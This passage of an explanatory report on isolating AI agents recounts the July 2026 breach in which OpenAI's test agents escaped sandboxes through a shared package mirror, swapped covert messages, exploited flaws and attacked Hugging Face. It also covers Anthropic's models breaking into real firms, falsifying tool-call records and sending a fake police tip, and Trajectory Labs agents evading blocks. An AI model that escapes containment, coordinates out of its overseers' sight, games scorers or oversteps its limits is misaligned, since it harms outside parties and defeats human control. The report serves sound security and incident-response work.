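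Goel measured some of these problems in a small experiment with an agent based on GPT-5.1. Without defences, the agent accessed secrets left in its environment in all ten runs of one scenario and followed instructions planted in a repository in nine of ten runs of another. In a third scenario, it used a general command tool in four of ten runs, although simple file tools were enough. Goel reports that light defences, such as removing the secrets from the environment, substantially reduced the unsafe behaviour. He designed the scenarios to illustrate the risks, so the rates don't apply to ordinary work.

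### The Five Eyes guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance comes from agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. The guidance begins by advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, never to give them broad or unrestricted access, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do, including dropping the task altogether.

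Its more specific recommendations on privilege, isolation and inventory fit the email example as follows:

| Area | Recommendation | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | Limit access to the exact resources, operations and time needed | The key reads one customer's invoices |
| Privilege | Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job ends | The key lasts two minutes |
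| Privilege | Stop agents from changing their own privileges, or delegating them without approval, an expiry time and a record | Neither agent can edit the gateway's rules |
| Privilege | Let designers or operators, not the agent, decide when a person must approve | Refunds always wait for staff |
| Isolation | Separate agents by function and control what passes between them | The form is the only link |
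| Isolation | Put high-risk agents in separate domains | The replying agent has its own segment |
| Isolation | Give agents no write access to logs | The gateway keeps the log |
| Inventory | Keep registries of agents and of third-party components | The company lists both agents and every MCP server |
| Inventory | Monitor changes to identities and privileges, and audit them regularly | Staff review any new permission |

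The guidance also proposes roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator" with clear boundaries between them, similar to the split between reading and replying. It suggests approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, adding approval by a person when the stakes are high. Using several agents may add less protection than expected if they tend to make the same mistakes. If two agents each wrongly approve 10% of bad requests, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only 1%. If they run the same model and read the same misleading text, both could approve close to 10%.

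The agencies don't report tests of these measures or rank them by importance, and companies are free to ignore them. The specific advice is also hard to reconcile with the opening, since an organisation that followed the opening and used agents only for low-risk tasks would have little need for rules about high-stakes actions. Read strictly, the opening advice would rule out both email agents, because customers' records are sensitive.

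### Permissions for open-ended work

A billing ticket is an easy case because the company knows beforehand what such tickets need. If a manager instead asks an agent to find out why sales in Norway fell, the agent may need the sales database, then the website's error logs, then a distributor's emails, and nobody can predict the full list. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the agent in effect writes a new program as it works, so there is also no fixed program to analyse.

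More detailed permission rules can make mistakes more likely. Eykholt and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. It had allowlists for the whole system, each agent, each session and each tool, with complicated rules about which took precedence. A user could easily write a valid policy that didn't match what they meant, and an automated audit might not detect the mismatch.

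Christodorescu and colleagues describe two partial solutions, CaMeL and FIDES, in which the agent first writes a program to complete the task. Conventional analysis can then trace where the data would go and show, for example, that the program would send sales figures to an outside address. This works only if the tools have clear meanings, such as "read sales by country". A click at some position on a screen is harder to analyse, so a system called ceLLMate applies its rules to the web requests that a browser agent's clicks produce. Deriving those rules automatically from a user's request is still an open problem.

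A company can also add permissions during the task. The Norway agent might start with access to the sales database, ask for the error logs if it finds a reason to, and get access to them for an hour. A person or a program then has to decide on each request, and a series of reasonable requests can still give the agent a dangerous combination of access.

Some limits don't require anyone to predict what a task needs. The company can deny every agent permission to delete backups. The gateway can also track what each session has done. Once the Norway agent has read both the sales database and the distributor's emails, the gateway can block it from sending any data out. The agent then has to give its findings to the manager, who can write to the distributor.

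## How a shared service defeated isolation in the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on its own machines broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given each test run its own sandbox without a direct internet connection. The agents got out mainly through a system they were allowed to use, an internal package mirror much like the invoicing company's.

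Three parties investigated the breach. Hugging Face published a notice on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it, and a detailed timeline later that month. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, describes what the agents did and wrote. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI.

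### The design before the incident

OpenAI's research environment ran each training or evaluation run in its own container. An agent might have a shell, a browser and a package installer inside it. Separate controls, which varied by task, limited what the container could contact. Some runs had no web access, and others could browse through WebCache, a service with centrally enforced rules.

Containers were not supposed to contact public package registries. They used internal mirrors instead, including OpenAI's own installation of Artifactory, a product of the software company JFrog. The mirror could contact the internet to fetch packages. Many runs logged in to it with the same credential. In the arrow notation used earlier, the design was:

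sandbox → mirror → internet

OpenAI intended the sandboxes to have no way to communicate with each other. But Wijk and colleagues note that Artifactory, the package mirror they shared, isn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, so agents could see what others were installing. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged messages through the mirror, which makes about 1.44 million possible sender-receiver pairs (1,200 × 1,199).

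A useful inventory entry for the mirror would have recorded which runs could write to it, which runs could read what others wrote, and which outside addresses it could contact. A plain list of systems would not have helped, because OpenAI knew it had a mirror.

### From a missing file to a message store

On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent tried to reach the internet through the mirror and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database left a note in the mirror for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 13 May, other agents were finding such notes and adding their own.

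The agents needed no software flaw to exchange these messages, because the shared credential let them write to the mirror as well as read from it. That access made the mirror a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw that made the mirror contact outside addresses for them. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't recognised the message store or its significance in early July.

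Agents in an unrelated run misused the supervised route on the same day. Through WebCache, they found six Hugging Face keys exposed on the public internet and used them to create a repository and a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion.

The open mirror also affected a new model. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI, dates the start of this model's training to 11 June. OpenAI trained it to persist with difficult tasks and work with other agents, and did not plan to release it. During training, the model could use the mirror and read messages that earlier agents had left. OpenAI later found that the model had probed surrounding systems more often as one of its training runs progressed, because probing sometimes earned a reward, and repairing the mirror could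 not remove this learned behavior.

### The June alert and the July repairs

The next stage involved ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work, to measure what its models could do. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved, some of which are probably impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the mirror.

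On 26 June, agents doing ExploitGym tasks used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator access to the mirror. They created their own accounts, which would remain after their runs ended.

A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day after detecting scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts this among several warnings that OpenAI missed or didn't act on.

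OpenAI gives no reason for the advice. Perhaps the alert looked like a normal part of the test, since a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce attacks. That would be a good reason to list beforehand which systems the agents may attack. The mirror was not a permitted target, so a rule to stop any run that attacked it would have settled whether to stop the run.

The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the mirror. On 5 July, responders found the unauthorised accounts, took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had rebuilt the mirror by the next day. They removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the requests agents could make. OpenAI also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

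These repairs closed the routes that responders had found, but the new mirror still served many runs and could contact the internet. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the mirror came online, agents used it to reach an outside website. By that afternoon they had a new message store. According to Wijk and colleagues, posting to the main message store required only the permissions needed to install packages, so removing the shared credential hadn't separated the runs.

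In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), the security specialist Jake Williams calls OpenAI's failure to add enough monitoring at this point "nothing short of negligence". His criticism is fair because OpenAI knew that agents had attacked the mirror for weeks, even though it could hardly have known about the flaw that would let them out again.

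### From the mirror to Hugging Face

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines around their sandboxes. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's outgoing network controls blocked the attempt. The agent got out by exploiting the mirror instead.

The agents also took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet without authentication. This gave them a computer outside OpenAI to work from.

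Any agent that found something useful could share it. Within three hours of the first post on the main message store, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. These messages and files included Hugging Face users' keys that an agent had found in a public dataset on 10 July.

On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in the software that Hugging Face uses to process datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters. About 700 agents took part. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

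Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses language models to sort alerts, detected the intrusion, and the company cut off access on 13 July. The attack had already slowed by then, as many of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended those runs but don't know why. OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were attacking anyone, so the slowdown was probably luck.

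### Where each boundary failed

In the table below, "absent" means no control separated the two sides, "misconfigured" means a control allowed more than the work needed, and "broken" means agents exploited a flaw to get past a control. OpenAI doesn't classify the failures this way, so some verdicts are inferences from its account.

| Boundary | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs that used the mirror | Absent | The first messages required no flaw, and many runs shared one credential |
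| Between the mirror's ordinary users and its administrators | Broken | Agents exploited unknown flaws in June and again on 13 July |
| Between the mirror and the internet | Probably misconfigured, and broken | Flaws let agents choose the destination, and no second control limited the mirror to package registries |
| Between WebCache users and outside sites | Misconfigured | Agents could upload to Hugging Face with keys they had found |
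| Between a sandbox and its virtual machine | Broken | Two agents gained full control on 9 July |
| Direct connections from the sandboxes to the internet | Held in the recorded attempt | The network controls blocked it |
| Between the mirror's container and its host | Broken | On 19 July agents used a publicly known flaw, so late patching may be partly to blame |
| Inside OpenAI's cluster | Misconfigured | Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that some service accounts had excessive permissions |
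| Between the internet and the application at Modal | Absent | The application required no authentication |
| Between Modal's customers | Held | Modal found no breach of its own isolation |
| Between Hugging Face's dataset workers and its other systems | Broken, then probably misconfigured | Flaws let code in, and credentials on the workers opened other systems |

If every run had used a separate mirror, a single agent could probably still have reached the internet, because each mirror would have had the same flaws, but it would have had to carry out the rest of the attack alone. Wijk and colleagues think even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved some of what the group did. Separate mirrors would therefore have limited the attack more than prevented it. To prevent it, OpenAI also needed a control outside the mirror to restrict where the mirror could connect,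 as Lampson's transitivity rule would require.

Unlike the established components in Anthropic's Cowork, Artifactory failed repeatedly. Willison notes that the release notes for one version list eight flaws credited to OpenAI. Buying a well-known mirror is still sensible, but it doesn't justify giving the mirror unrestricted access to the internet.

### The shutdown

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI's agents were meanwhile still working inside its own network. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual activity by accounts linked to the mirror. OpenAI's timeline shows what happened next:

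| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | The tool raises the alert |
| 14:43 | Agents steal more credentials; with these and others they read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of a machine that hosts the mirror |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin to stop the ExploitGym runs |

The secrets included keys to the mirror and to the monitoring tool's sensors. The agents read the secrets at least two and a half hours after the alert, and the responders took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping runs. If the responders had revoked the suspicious accounts' credentials while they investigated, they might have prevented much of this.

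In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and ended six of the agents' workloads. Later that day, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. The company also denied all outgoing connections from the research sandboxes, at least at first, and removed the mirror from that environment.

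OpenAI's staff also found Hugging Face keys among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. When the staff asked Hugging Face to replace the keys, they learned that it had already replaced two of them because of its own breach. OpenAI then realized that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads using the persistent model's family were shut down and that its weights were locked. On 25 July, according to the report, OpenAI "stopped all training and inference" related to the model and stopped work on models derived from it. OpenAI doesn't say what was still running on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the family, which was handling a small amount of traffic.

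The late discovery was an inventory failure. A list of busy services can miss a checkpoint that few people use. With a register of every checkpoint, responders could have checked their list of shutdowns for gaps, and scans of storage and network logs might have found any checkpoints missing from the register.

### An order for cutting agents off

The case suggests a general order for cutting agents off. OpenAI's responders didn't follow it, because they started with the running evaluations. Nobody has tested this order against others.

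1. **Credentials.** Revoke the agents' keys, any accounts they created and any keys that can produce new credentials. On 19 July, a different model in a separate run found material that earlier agents had left in the mirror, including a stolen signing key, and used it to become an administrator again. Deleting an account doesn't help much if somebody can still issue a new credential.

2. **Egress.** Block outgoing traffic from the sandboxes and from every shared service they can use. Blocking only the sandboxes would have left the mirror open. Then contact the owners of any outside systems the agents have taken over, because the company can't shut those down itself.

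3. **Queues.** Cancel waiting jobs, turn off automatic restarts and close message stores. OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the message store and joined the attack. A message store works like a queue, because a new agent can pick up a request after the agent that wrote it has stopped.

4. **Running copies.** Stop the harnesses and the model instances, including sub-agents and anything the agents have started on other machines. If the queues are still open, new copies may replace the stopped ones.

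5. **Stored weights.** Find every checkpoint, including those of derived models, and move them to restricted storage so that nobody restarts one by mistake. OpenAI did this and began changing the encryption keys as well.

6. **Evidence.** Finish collecting logs, disks and messages, and check whether the agents could have altered them. This step comes last because it takes longest, but responders should copy whatever an earlier step would destroy before they take that step.

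Stopping the running copies first would end the harm sooner if the company had a switch that reliably stopped all of them. OpenAI didn't have one and is now building it. Without such a switch, some copies will keep running for a while, so it is better to remove their keys and routes out first.

The first two steps should happen close together, because an agent that still has a network route can look for another credential. When Hugging Face revoked the stolen keys, some agents noticed that they had stopped working, and at least one considered creating a new key.

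Evidence also needs protection before an incident. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages but can't rule it out. A log that the agents could not write to would have removed the doubt.

Responders also need a way to analyse the logs they collect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the logs, and the stolen credentials in them, within the company. The company advises others to have such a model ready before an incident.

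### OpenAI's redesign

OpenAI's report describes a new security architecture that assumes any single workload, service or machine may fail. The measures match the failures fairly closely:

| Measure | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| Limit outgoing connections to approved destinations, including indirect routes through shared services, cloud systems and private links | The network controls blocked a direct connection, but agents went through the mirror |
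| Forbid high-risk workloads any direct or transitive internet access, apart from a cached service for particular work | Cyber evaluations had the same kind of mirror access as ordinary research |
| Prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries | On 19 July agents created new entry points from the internet into OpenAI's cloud network |
| Run high-risk code in sandboxes based on virtual machines | Agents escaped from containers |
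| Enforce network rules both at the sandbox and in the wider cluster | Once agents controlled the mirror, nothing else stopped its outgoing traffic |
| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services | The mirror connected the runs to one another and to the internet |
| Test the environment regularly with OpenAI's own models | Agents found flaws before OpenAI did |
| Monitor accounts, networks and machines consistently, and add tripwires | OpenAI saw separate warning signs over two months but didn't connect them |
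| Build tools that stop evaluations by workload, agent or task | Responders took hours to begin stopping runs on 19 July |

The most important change is the ban on transitive internet access, because it covers any service an agent might use next. Virtual machines alone would not have been enough, since on 9 July two agents took over the ones around their sandboxes.

The exception for a cached internet service could create another message store if several runs can change the same cache, and OpenAI doesn't say whether each run will have its own copy. The two layers of network rules also have to be independent, because the second adds little if one set of stolen administrator credentials can change both. Such a theft is plausible, since the agents read hundreds of secrets in one place on 19 July.

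None of these measures would have changed the decision of 27 June, when the monitoring worked but people chose to let the run continue. Elsewhere in its plan, OpenAI addresses this with a new system that monitors models' written reasoning and pages staff about the most severe alerts at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. That rule would have stopped the June run, because the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real. OpenAI claims the system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed the system knowing what had happened.

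The plan has no register of checkpoints, although missing a checkpoint was one of the clearest failures in the response. It describes much of the work as under way and gives few completion dates. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI seems to agree, since it also plans to change how it trains its models.

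### Where the accounts differ

Accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the conclusion, from the summary of Hugging Face's timeline, that the agents wanted to steal the test solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already generate the flag for any task. In their written reasoning, the agents assumed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI's set-up had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags.

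Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of the agents' motive because they had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the actions it recovered. But Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the transcripts. They warn that it made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The motive matters for security because a company that thinks agents will only look for answers may protect the answers and leave other systems open.

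Other differences are smaller:

- OpenAI says an agent found 14 valid Hugging Face keys on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues mention two working ones.
- OpenAI says that no attempt it observed to falsify records of tool calls affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them, all of them small tests. The two statements may concern different records, but neither report explains the difference.
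- Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives 04:01 on 9 July as the time of the first command with full privileges that Hugging Face recovered from the outside sandbox. OpenAI dates the first code it knows of there to 08:30.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions and reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently related to the benchmarks. OpenAI's report adds detail about credentials and code, including an attempted change to a private repository. Hugging Face never merged or released that change.

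There is much less evidence to compare on isolation itself. OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, which began on 26 June, and almost all their transcripts come from 7 July or later. Their remit excluded OpenAI's safeguards, response and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings, but OpenAI had engaged it as an adviser. The public therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June, the repairs in early July and the shutdown.

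That account has several gaps. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues describe the prompt only in general terms, as telling the agents to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI also doesn't explain why its staff let the June run continue, why the team that noticed forbidden internet access in May didn't trigger a wider response, or how it overlooked a running checkpoint until 29 July.

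## Testing isolation and judging how far to rely on it

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided to ban nearly all internet access for its high-risk workloads, whether direct or through other systems. To find out whether such a rule works, a company has to try to get around it, then decide how much a failed attempt proves.

### Turning a boundary into a test

An isolation rule can be tested only if it's clear what would violate it. "Evaluations run in a secure environment" is too vague to test, but a single connection would disprove "No evaluation container reaches the internet." Engineers call a rule like the second an invariant, meaning that it must always hold. Many isolation measures can be written this way. For instance, the rule about files in the table below combines two of the controls that NVIDIA considers mandatory for coding agents.

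| Rule | Automatic test | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation container reaches the internet | From inside a container, try to contact a test server that the company keeps on the internet, both directly and through every permitted service | The test server receives nothing, and the firewall logs each attempt |
| No sandbox can leave data for another | Write a random number everywhere that one sandbox can write, then search for it from another sandbox | The search finds nothing |
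| No agent can write outside its workspace or change its configuration files | Try both from a shell in the sandbox | The operating system refuses |
| A revoked key stops working within a minute | Revoke a test key and keep using it | Every system refuses it after a minute |

If the test server receives nothing, the boundary may have blocked the script, or the server may have crashed. The company should therefore also run the script from a machine with internet access and check that it reaches the server.

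An isolation test has to attempt the forbidden action, because the settings show only what somebody intended. In SC Media, Ziv Karliner of Pillar Security distinguishes between a policy that an agent should follow and a control that stops it. He advises teams to repeat their tests whenever models, tools, integrations or permissions change materially. A script can run the tests after every change to a firewall rule or container, and should also run them on a schedule because a supplier may change something without telling anyone.

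Long tasks may need checks while they run. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, says that an agent can acquire new capabilities as it works and should be reassessed each time it does (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

Staff can compare network logs with the inventory to find routes that nobody thought to test. If a connection appears in the logs but not in the inventory, either the inventory is missing an entry or the boundary has a hole. The comparison won't reveal misuse of a permitted connection, such as the upload from Cowork to a stranger's account.

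These tests would have found some of the year's failures. In July, Anthropic discovered that some of its evaluations had internet access when they should have been offline. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), careful checks of every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner. One connection attempt from each environment might have been enough to detect it.

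At OpenAI, writing a random number in one sandbox and searching for it from another would probably have revealed that agents could store messages on the package mirror, because they needed no software flaw to leave notes there. But a connection test that sent only ordinary requests through the mirror would probably have passed, because the agents got out through flaws that nobody knew about.

### What 300 clean runs prove

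Suppose a company gives agents 300 representative tasks and none of them breaks out. If each run has a probability *p* of a breach, and the runs are independent, the probability of 300 clean runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1% this is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so a rate above 1% would have produced at least one breach more than 95% of the time. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. For any large number of clean runs *n*, the limit is roughly:

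*p* ≤ 3 ÷ *n*

A large AI developer might run 100,000 agent tasks a day. A 1% breach rate would mean 1,000 breaches a day, and 300 clean runs can't rule that out. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the developer needs many more runs to support a much lower limit. To claim at most one expected breach a day, it needs 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 clean runs, which take three days. To claim at most one a year, it needs three years of clean runs, and its models and network will have changed long before then.

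The 300 runs may also provide less evidence than their number suggests. If the company did ten runs in each of 30 environments, a firewall mistake in one environment will affect all ten of its runs. For mistakes of that kind, the company has only 30 independent tests, and the limit rises to nearly 10%.

Most agents may never try to cross the boundary, in which case their runs are weak evidence of its strength. If only six of the 300 tried, the company has seen the boundary hold six times. A boundary that stopped 61% of attempts would still hold six times in a row about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05), so the failure rate per attempt could be as high as 39%.

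Logs should record attempts and preparations as well as breaches. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran the scripts, so a count of breaches would omit this case.

The calculation also assumes that the company notices every breach. If its monitoring misses half of them, the limit doubles to 2%. Anthropic, for example, missed a case in July, when it reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. The review had left out some transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a further case, from January, while assembling files for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found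 no others of similar severity.

By the time of the July disclosure, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations that Claude had attacked, and those two hadn't noticed the break-ins either. A breach rate based only on complaints would have been zero.

### Why agents make test runs unrepresentative

The formula works best for failures that happen at random, such as a machine part breaking. An agent may instead search for a gap, and how hard it searches depends on its task. Drawing on work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions under which unintended hacking is a risk: the task is difficult or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have many tools, and the scoring ignores harm to other people. A test made up of 300 solvable bug reports meets few of these conditions, so a clean result is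 weak evidence of how an agent will behave when given an impossible task.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of the summer's break-ins because none had given a model a task with no permitted solution along with mixed signs about whether its surroundings were real. Anthropic has since built such a test. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. These rates may not apply outside the test. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

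The number of runs matters too. Suppose a boundary has a gap that agents find in one run out of 10,000. The company has a 97% chance of seeing no breach in 300 test runs (0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97). At 100,000 runs a day, about ten agents will find the gap on the first day. If agents can share what they learn, as they did through OpenAI's package mirror, later agents won't have to search for the gap, so the breach rate will rise even if the boundary stays the same.

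A better test gives the most capable model available impossible tasks and plenty of time, and lets it work with other copies of itself. The result estimates risk under hard conditions, so it will overstate the risk of ordinary work. Such a test is also dangerous and needs stronger isolation than the system it imitates. The safety company Trajectory Labs learned this in October, when its test agents attacked another organisation's website.

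### When two layers fail together

Companies often respond to an imperfect boundary by adding another. If two layers each fail in 1% of runs, independently of each other, both fail in 0.01% of runs (0.01 × 0.01). At 100,000 runs a day, that is 10 breaches a day. If a single cause disables both layers, they can fail together in up to 1% of runs, or 1,000 breaches a day. At that upper limit, two layers protect no better than one.

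Most pairs of layers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a share *c* of each layer's failures comes from a common cause, and the rest are independent. If each layer fails with probability *p*, both fail with a probability of about:

*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

With *c* = 10% and *p* = 1%, this is about 0.11%, or 108 breaches a day. A small common cause makes both layers fail together almost eleven times as often as they would if they were fully independent. The company usually gains more by removing the common cause than by making either layer slightly more reliable.

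A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can fail for the same reason as the model. In the most serious of the summer's cases, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and it continued its attack. When Anthropic later tested monitors that read the model's reasoning, they missed this case because they accepted the same argument and concluded that nobody would be harmed. A monitor that looked only at network connections would not have seen that argument.

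Nvidia sells two layers that it designed to be more independent. Republic World's *OpenShell And Sentry Watchdog* describes OpenShell, a software sandbox, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on a separate processor and can quarantine an agent. Taking over the computer that runs the agent shouldn't disable Sentry. But customers still have to write the rules for their agents, and separate hardware won't help if both layers apply a rule with the same mistake.

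### What failed in the other cases of 2026

Anthropic's break-ins happened in evaluations that Irregular, an outside testing company, had built. Claude's task in each was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag, much as in ExploitGym. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after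 it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic at first described the cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. In September it withdrew part of that claim after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real. Both accounts can be true, since the missing boundary made the attacks possible and the models' conduct then gave little protection. So far the evidence comes from Anthropic, though METR has agreed to investigate independently.

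Meta had a similar case with the same contractor. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside company's systems during a test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026). A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. One supplier's mistakes can thus cause failures at several AI developers. TechTarget also reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, used an unintended internet connection to look up answers on GitHub.

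Green (2026) writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that on 20 September an OpenAI agent got past a filter on domain-name lookups and used the lookup system to contact an outside chatbot. A boundary existed, but it let this one kind of traffic through. Green writes that OpenAI then paused further training runs of its latest internal model, and also mentions a milder case in which Google's Gemini attacked some websites.

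The agents in Anthropic's next disclosure already had internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the cases into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a token or fee that restricted access to data
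- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a web tool

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and reports minimal effects. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a homicide while working through sample tasks on random web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. The police department's system marked the tip as spam. The department says Claude sent it on 18 July and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later.

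Anthropic then extended its restrictions on live internet access to all internal evaluations. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*, the restrictions will remain until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. Anthropic says its automatic blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in tests. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since the company already knew about those cases.

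The Trajectory Labs case began on 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory Labs told about 40 agents, based on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, never to stop or give up. Their task was to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that didn't exist. The agents turned to the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the benchmark. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests and 487 messages, sometimes posing as Epoch AI employees.

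Trajectory Labs agreed to continue on a local copy of the website and added restrictions one at a time. Some agents still found the real site. When the company blocked an address the agents were using, they switched to another, and when it blocked direct connections, one agent went through an outside service that reads web pages. Agents also turned a package cache into a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents had done with the package mirror. In a final phase without internet access, some agents tried to disable a fake control that appeared to block the network.

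Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that the agents accessed no private data. GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?* reports that Epoch AI hasn't verified which model was involved, and that Trajectory Labs suspended all its safety tests on 2 November. The company now recommends strict isolation for such tests, even those unrelated to cyber security.

| Case | Intended internet access | What failed | Would a connection test have found it? |
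|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with Irregular | None | The connection was open | Yes |
| Meta with Irregular | None | The connection was open | Yes |
| Kimi K3 | None | The connection was open | Yes |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Restricted | The filter let some lookups through | Only if the test included lookups |
| Anthropic, disclosed in October | Allowed, with limits | Agents got around tool limits, and instructions left gaps | Mostly no, because the connections were permitted |
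| Trajectory Labs | Allowed, then partly blocked | Each new block left other routes open | Partly, if it tried indirect routes |

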